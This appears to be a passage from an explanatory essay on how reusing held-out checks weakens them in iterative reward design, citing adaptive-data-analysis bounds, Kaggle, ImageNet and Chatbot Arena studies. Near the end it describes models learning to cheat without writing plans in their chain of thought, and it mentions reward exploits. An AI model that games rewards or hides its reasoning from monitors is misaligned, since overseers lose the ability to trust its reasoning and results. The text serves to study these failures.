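A designer who tests several rewards needs all the estimates to be accurate at once. The chance that at least one of $K$ estimates is badly wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is called a union bound. Setting $K \times 2e^{-2n\tau^2}$ to 5% gives

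$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40K)}{2000}}.$$

$K$ is hard to determine when each reward depends on earlier results. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) counts every sequence of answers the check could have given. Each sequence might have led the designer to a different reward, so the bound has to cover all the rewards the designer *might* have tested. The count treats everything else as fixed in advance, including the designer's ideas and the random numbers used in training.

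Suppose a designer tries up to twenty rewards, hears only "fail" until one passes, and then stops. Each reward after the first is whatever this designer writes after that many failures in a row, so there are twenty possible rewards. If the designer hears "pass" or "fail" and keeps working either way, there are two possible second rewards, four possible third rewards and 524,288 possible twentieth rewards, for a total of $2^{20} - 1$ over all twenty attempts.

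| What the designer learns from the check | Possible rewards, $K$ | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, one result | 1 | 4.3 points |
| Up to twenty rewards, only "fail" until the first pass | 20 | 5.8 points |
| Twenty rewards, "pass" or "fail" each time | 1,048,575 | 9.4 points |
| Twenty rewards, the exact success rate each time | About $1001^{19}$ | 26 points |

If a pass requires a measured rate of 90%, a single reward that passes has a true rate of at least 85.7%, with 95% confidence. In the third row, the guarantee drops to 80.6%. A designer who wrote all twenty rewards before seeing any results would have a bound of 5.8 points, even if the check reported exact rates, because no result could influence a later reward.

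Watching the failed episodes reveals far more than a success rate does. A list of which of the 1,000 episodes failed gives the designer 1,000 yes-or-no answers, so there are $2^{1000}$ possible second rewards and the bound for that reward is 59 points. After three such lists, the bound exceeds 100 points and so guarantees nothing. A video of each failure contains even more information. Watching the videos probably does much less harm than the bound allows, but the calculation can no longer rule the harm out.

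A designer with a simulator can often avoid the problem by generating 1,000 new test episodes after writing each reward. The bound for twenty rewards then stays at 5.8 points, even if the designer watches every failure. Reuse is harder to avoid when new test cases are hard to obtain, as with trials on patients or dilemmas that experts write by hand.

This kind of bound doesn't cover new types of situations or faults that the check can't measure. A thousand episodes on grass and dirt can accurately measure success on those surfaces, but they can't show how well an agent will do on lava. A care robot might complete every test episode while hurting the patient each time, and the estimate of its success rate would still be correct.

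### A check that reveals as little as possible

Dwork and colleagues also designed Thresholdout, a way to reuse held-out data safely. The designer works freely with a development set but can consult the held-out set only through a program. The steps below use Thresholdout to estimate a policy's success rate.

1. The designer submits a policy, and the program measures its success rate on both sets.
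2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the development rate. The designer learns only that the held-out rate is close to it.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out rate with some random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, so the designer can't find the held-out rate by submitting slightly different policies and watching for the answer to change. If the threshold is 4 points, a policy with rates of 93% and 92% gets the answer 93%. One with rates of 93% and 80% might get 81%, and uses one unit of the budget. The noise keeps any single held-out episode from having much effect on the answers, which limits how closely a designer can fit a policy to those episodes.

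The researchers demonstrated the danger on random data. They generated 10,000 development examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label decided by a coin toss. An analyst kept the numbers that showed the same relation to the label in both sets, then picked the 500 that seemed most related to it in the development set. A classifier built from them appeared to be over 63% accurate on the held-out set, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. Thresholdout prevented the analyst from fitting the held-out data. In a second experiment, where 20 of the numbers were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

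Few reward designers would benefit from the formal guarantee, however. The theorem's constants require about 23 million held-out episodes to test twenty rewards to within 5 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of five. Twenty separate sets of about 1,340 new episodes would give the same accuracy with fewer than 27,000 in total. The method saves data only when someone runs many thousands of tests. Dwork and colleagues say their constants are not meant for direct use, and they used laxer settings in their own experiments. A designer with a few dozen rewards can still use the principle that a held-out check stays informative longer if it reveals less.

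### What reuse has done in practice

Two studies from 2019 found that reusing held-out data had done little harm in image recognition and data-science competitions, although the worst-case bounds allowed for much more.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants could submit repeatedly and see their score on one part of the test data, while a second part, kept secret until the end, decided the winner. If entrants had been fitting the first part, their scores on it would have risen while their scores on the second part stalled. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the two scores usually rose together. One competition where they didn't had split its data unevenly.

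The best entries showed somewhat more sign of overfitting than the rest, though typically by less than 1 point of accuracy. The main exceptions had very little test data. One used only 90 public examples, and another drew its 4,000 examples from seven people.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that researchers had been tuning their models on for almost a decade. They copied the original procedure as closely as they could, but accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. Years of tuning doesn't appear to have caused the fall, since it should have hurt the newest models most. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, less than AlexNet, an early neural network, which fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The researchers concluded that the new photographs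 were slightly harder, and they could recover the old accuracies by selecting the easiest ones.

The retest is only partly reassuring for someone patching a reward. The old test still showed which model was better, but not how well it would do on photographs from almost the same source. The ranking is enough for a designer choosing between two rewards, but a designer deciding whether a robot is safe enough to release needs to know how often it will fail.

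One explanation for the small effect of reuse is that researchers often check only whether a model beats the previous best and ignore those that don't. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) attributes this idea to Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt. Used this way, a check reveals little about the held-out data, as in the second row of the table. Similarity between models also reduces the effect, because models that make mostly the same mistakes give a researcher fewer chances to pick a lucky one.

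Later work suggests that reusing held-out data is often, but not always, harmless. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined searches over the adjustable settings of learning algorithms and found some overtuning in about 40% of them. Overtuning occurs when a search ends with a setting that scores better in validation than one it had already found but does worse on new data.

### When developers can choose which score to publish

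Reuse seems to have mattered more on Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many private versions of a model there before release without publishing all the scores. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

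In a simulation, choosing the best of 20 versions raised the expected score by about 50 points, roughly enough to win 57% of votes against an equal rival. Some of that gain was real because the simulated versions differed in quality. To see the effect of luck alone, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model to the real site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each, so the difference could easily be chance, but a company that published only the higher score would still have benefited from it.

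Companies could also learn what Arena users tend to ask. When Singh's team increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test closely related to the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added data had limited benefit for other tasks.

Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, so they had an interest in the outcome. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed several figures, including a claim that testing before release could add more than 100 points. The site's operators also said that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected that companies could still test dozens of versions and release whichever scored highest. If the public score counted only votes cast after the company chose a version, luck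 in the private tests would not raise that score, but the company could still pick the version that suited Arena users best.

Kaggle guarded against this by using the secret data to decide the winner and keeping entrants from choosing an entry by its secret score. Its questions also had fixed answers, while Arena votes depend on what people like, as does patching a reward when a person judges the behavior. Designers also watch their failures, which Kaggle entrants couldn't do on either part of the test data. The competitions therefore probably make reuse look safer than it is in a patching loop.

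### Choosing what to hold out

Environments are the easiest thing to reserve. In Booth's experiment, 11 rewards were correct in the easy layout but wrong in the hard one. One reserved layout with the food and water in opposite corners could have exposed all 11. If the designer uses a method like He and Dragan's to search for environments that break the reward, the environments it finds belong in the development set. The reserved set should represent the environments the agent will meet after release, or the agent's success rate on it will be hard to interpret.

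Held-out environments still use the designer's measure of success. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the two new methods kept their lead on the 14 tasks not used in development. But benchmarks scored those tasks too, and a humanoid robot can score well on a held-out task while flailing its limbs.

Training with a different algorithm tests the reward rather than one particular policy. It can expose reward overfitting, and a stronger algorithm may find an exploit that the first one missed. But a failure is harder to interpret, because the new algorithm may have unsuitable settings. A designer who plans to release only the existing policy may also decide that such a failure doesn't matter if that policy passes its own checks.

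Some patching loops start each new policy from the previous one, so the final policy's success may depend on what it learned from rewards the designer has since discarded. Retraining from scratch also removes this possible source of success. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied a similar problem in rewards that a neural network learns from comparisons of behavior. They trained an agent alongside the reward, then froze the reward and used it to train a new agent.

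In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the researchers varied how long the first agent trained while the reward was still being learned. More training improved the first agent but made the new one worse. They think that when the first agent ran well, most of the comparisons involved good running, so the reward gave poor guidance to a new agent that couldn't yet run. Someone who evaluated only the first agent would have preferred the reward that was worse for training a new one.

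In a simpler task with two rooms, some new agents trained on a single learned reward scored almost nothing because the reward was too high in places the first agent had seldom visited. Averaging five learned rewards eliminated these failures, though it made little difference to the first agents. These were small tasks with simulated preferences, so the results don't show how often hand-written rewards fail in this way. A designer can test a particular reward for this failure with a few extra training runs.

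Measurements that the designer hasn't used to tune the reward are the best protection against faults that don't show on video. For the care robot, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares the force on the patient's arm with the limits for contact between robots and people in a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization. The people who wrote the specification had no part in designing the reward, so they are less likely to have overlooked the same problems as the designer. Force stops being a held-out check once the designer adds a force penalty and adjusts it until the readings look acceptable. The team should still measure force, but it would need something else, such as the patient's reports of pain, to detect whatever the penalty misses.

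### Controlling how often people consult the check

The team can calculate these bounds only if it knows how often it consulted the check and what it learned each time. Its log should therefore include failures and abandoned versions as well as every patch. The log also gives the team a list of old faults to test for again after a redesign. Similarly, Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time.

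A stopping rule fixed in advance keeps the number of possible histories small. Dwork and colleagues describe a second method, SparseValidate, that answers only yes or no and allows a fixed number of failures. If a team checks up to twenty updates against the same 1,000 episodes and agrees in advance to retire the set after the second failure, the bound is 6.7 points, compared with 9.4 if the team could continue after any number of failures.

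Without a rule for when to stop tuning, people tend to stop when the score looks good. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports stopping after 24 configurations, when the latest one led the starting method by 0.21. A score that leads people to stop is more likely than most to be a lucky one. The paper's results on the 14 untouched tasks don't have that problem.

*The Generic Holdout* points out that when scientists commit to their hypotheses before collecting data, they can't use the data to form better ones. A reward designer can still experiment freely in the development environments, and needs to commit in advance only to the number of held-out tests, the passing score and the response to a failure.

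Outside evaluators can enforce these commitments and may notice faults the designer habitually overlooks. But the Arena was also an outside evaluator, and its private tests gave companies repeated feedback. If an evaluator sends the designer a full transcript of every failure, the check stops being informative as quickly as it would if the designer ran it. Keeping the test cases secret helps only if the evaluator also limits the number of attempts and the detail in the results it reports.

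### What laboratories keep out of training

For language models, the most discussed held-out signal is the chain of thought. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that penalizing a model for writing down plans to cheat could teach it to cheat without writing them down. The company advised developers not to optimize strongly against the chain of thought. In September 2026 it stated that its graders do not see the chain of thought. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic similarly warned against training on close copies of test scenarios.

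Hiding the chain of thought from graders removes the most direct pressure on it, because a grader can't penalize text it never sees. But in a patching loop, the developer is a second optimizer. Suppose a developer reads the chain of thought, notices a plan to cheat, patches the reward for the final answer and retrains the model until such plans no longer appear. The developer has then selected a model partly by what it wrote in its chain of thought, even though no grader saw it.

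When developers keep patching a reward until plans to cheat disappear from the model's written reasoning, they are selecting for reasoning that doesn't mention cheating. This selection is much weaker than training, and it may do a lot of good if the patches remove the incentive to cheat. But the plans could also disappear because the model no longer writes them down, so their absence is less reassuring after ten such patches than before the first. Readers who know only what the graders see therefore can't tell how much the developers themselves have relied on the model's reasoning.

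### What to do after a held-out failure

A failure on a held-out check is informative because the designer hasn't patched against that check. In the earlier example, designs that had passed the first test were equally likely to be good or bad. If one of them then fails an independent second check, it is bad with probability 90%. Even if the checks overlap enough that 70% of the bad designs also pass the second, a design that fails it is bad with probability 75%.

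When a design fails the check, the designer can discard it and write another without asking why it failed. The designer then learns only that the design failed, which preserves most of the check's value. This makes sense when training takes little compute and the designer has other ideas to try. If the check showed that a robot can injure a patient, though, it would be strange not to ask why, since the next design may well have the same fault.

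The team can instead study the failure and patch the design, accepting that the check becomes part of development. Suppose the failed design has a 90% chance of being bad, and the patch has an even chance of fixing it if so. The patched design then has a 55% chance of being good. Suppose also that a good design passes either the old check or a new one 90% of the time. If the team reuses the old check, and 70% of the designs that are still bad now pass it, a pass raises the chance that the design is good to only 61%. Passing a new, independent check that lets through 10% of bad designs would raise it to 92%. The figures are illustrative, but they show why a team that plans a patch should also plan to replace the check that prompted it.

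A team can prepare for this by dividing its held-out episodes into sealed sets before testing begins. With 3,000 episodes in three sets, it can open one set per reward, watch every failure and add those episodes to the development data. The error bound is 4.9 points for each of the three tests. Keeping all 3,000 together and revealing only "pass" or "fail" would lower the bound to 3.1 points, but the designer wouldn't learn what went wrong.

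Someone who doesn't write rewards could also examine the failures and give the designer only a general description, such as "uses too much force." If the designer is only ever told "pass" or one of eight such descriptions, three rewards tested on the same 1,000 episodes have an error bound of 6.4 points. The description gives the designer some help with the diagnosis, and because the designer never sees the particular episodes, the fix is more likely to cover the whole class of fault.

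Some checks have no good replacement. A laboratory may have only one method that detects a certain kind of deception, and a hospital may have few patients willing to test a robot. If such a check finds a serious fault, the team still has to fix the fault or abandon the system. After a fix, passing the same check is weaker evidence than passing it the first time would have been, so the team may need to limit where the system operates until it has another test.
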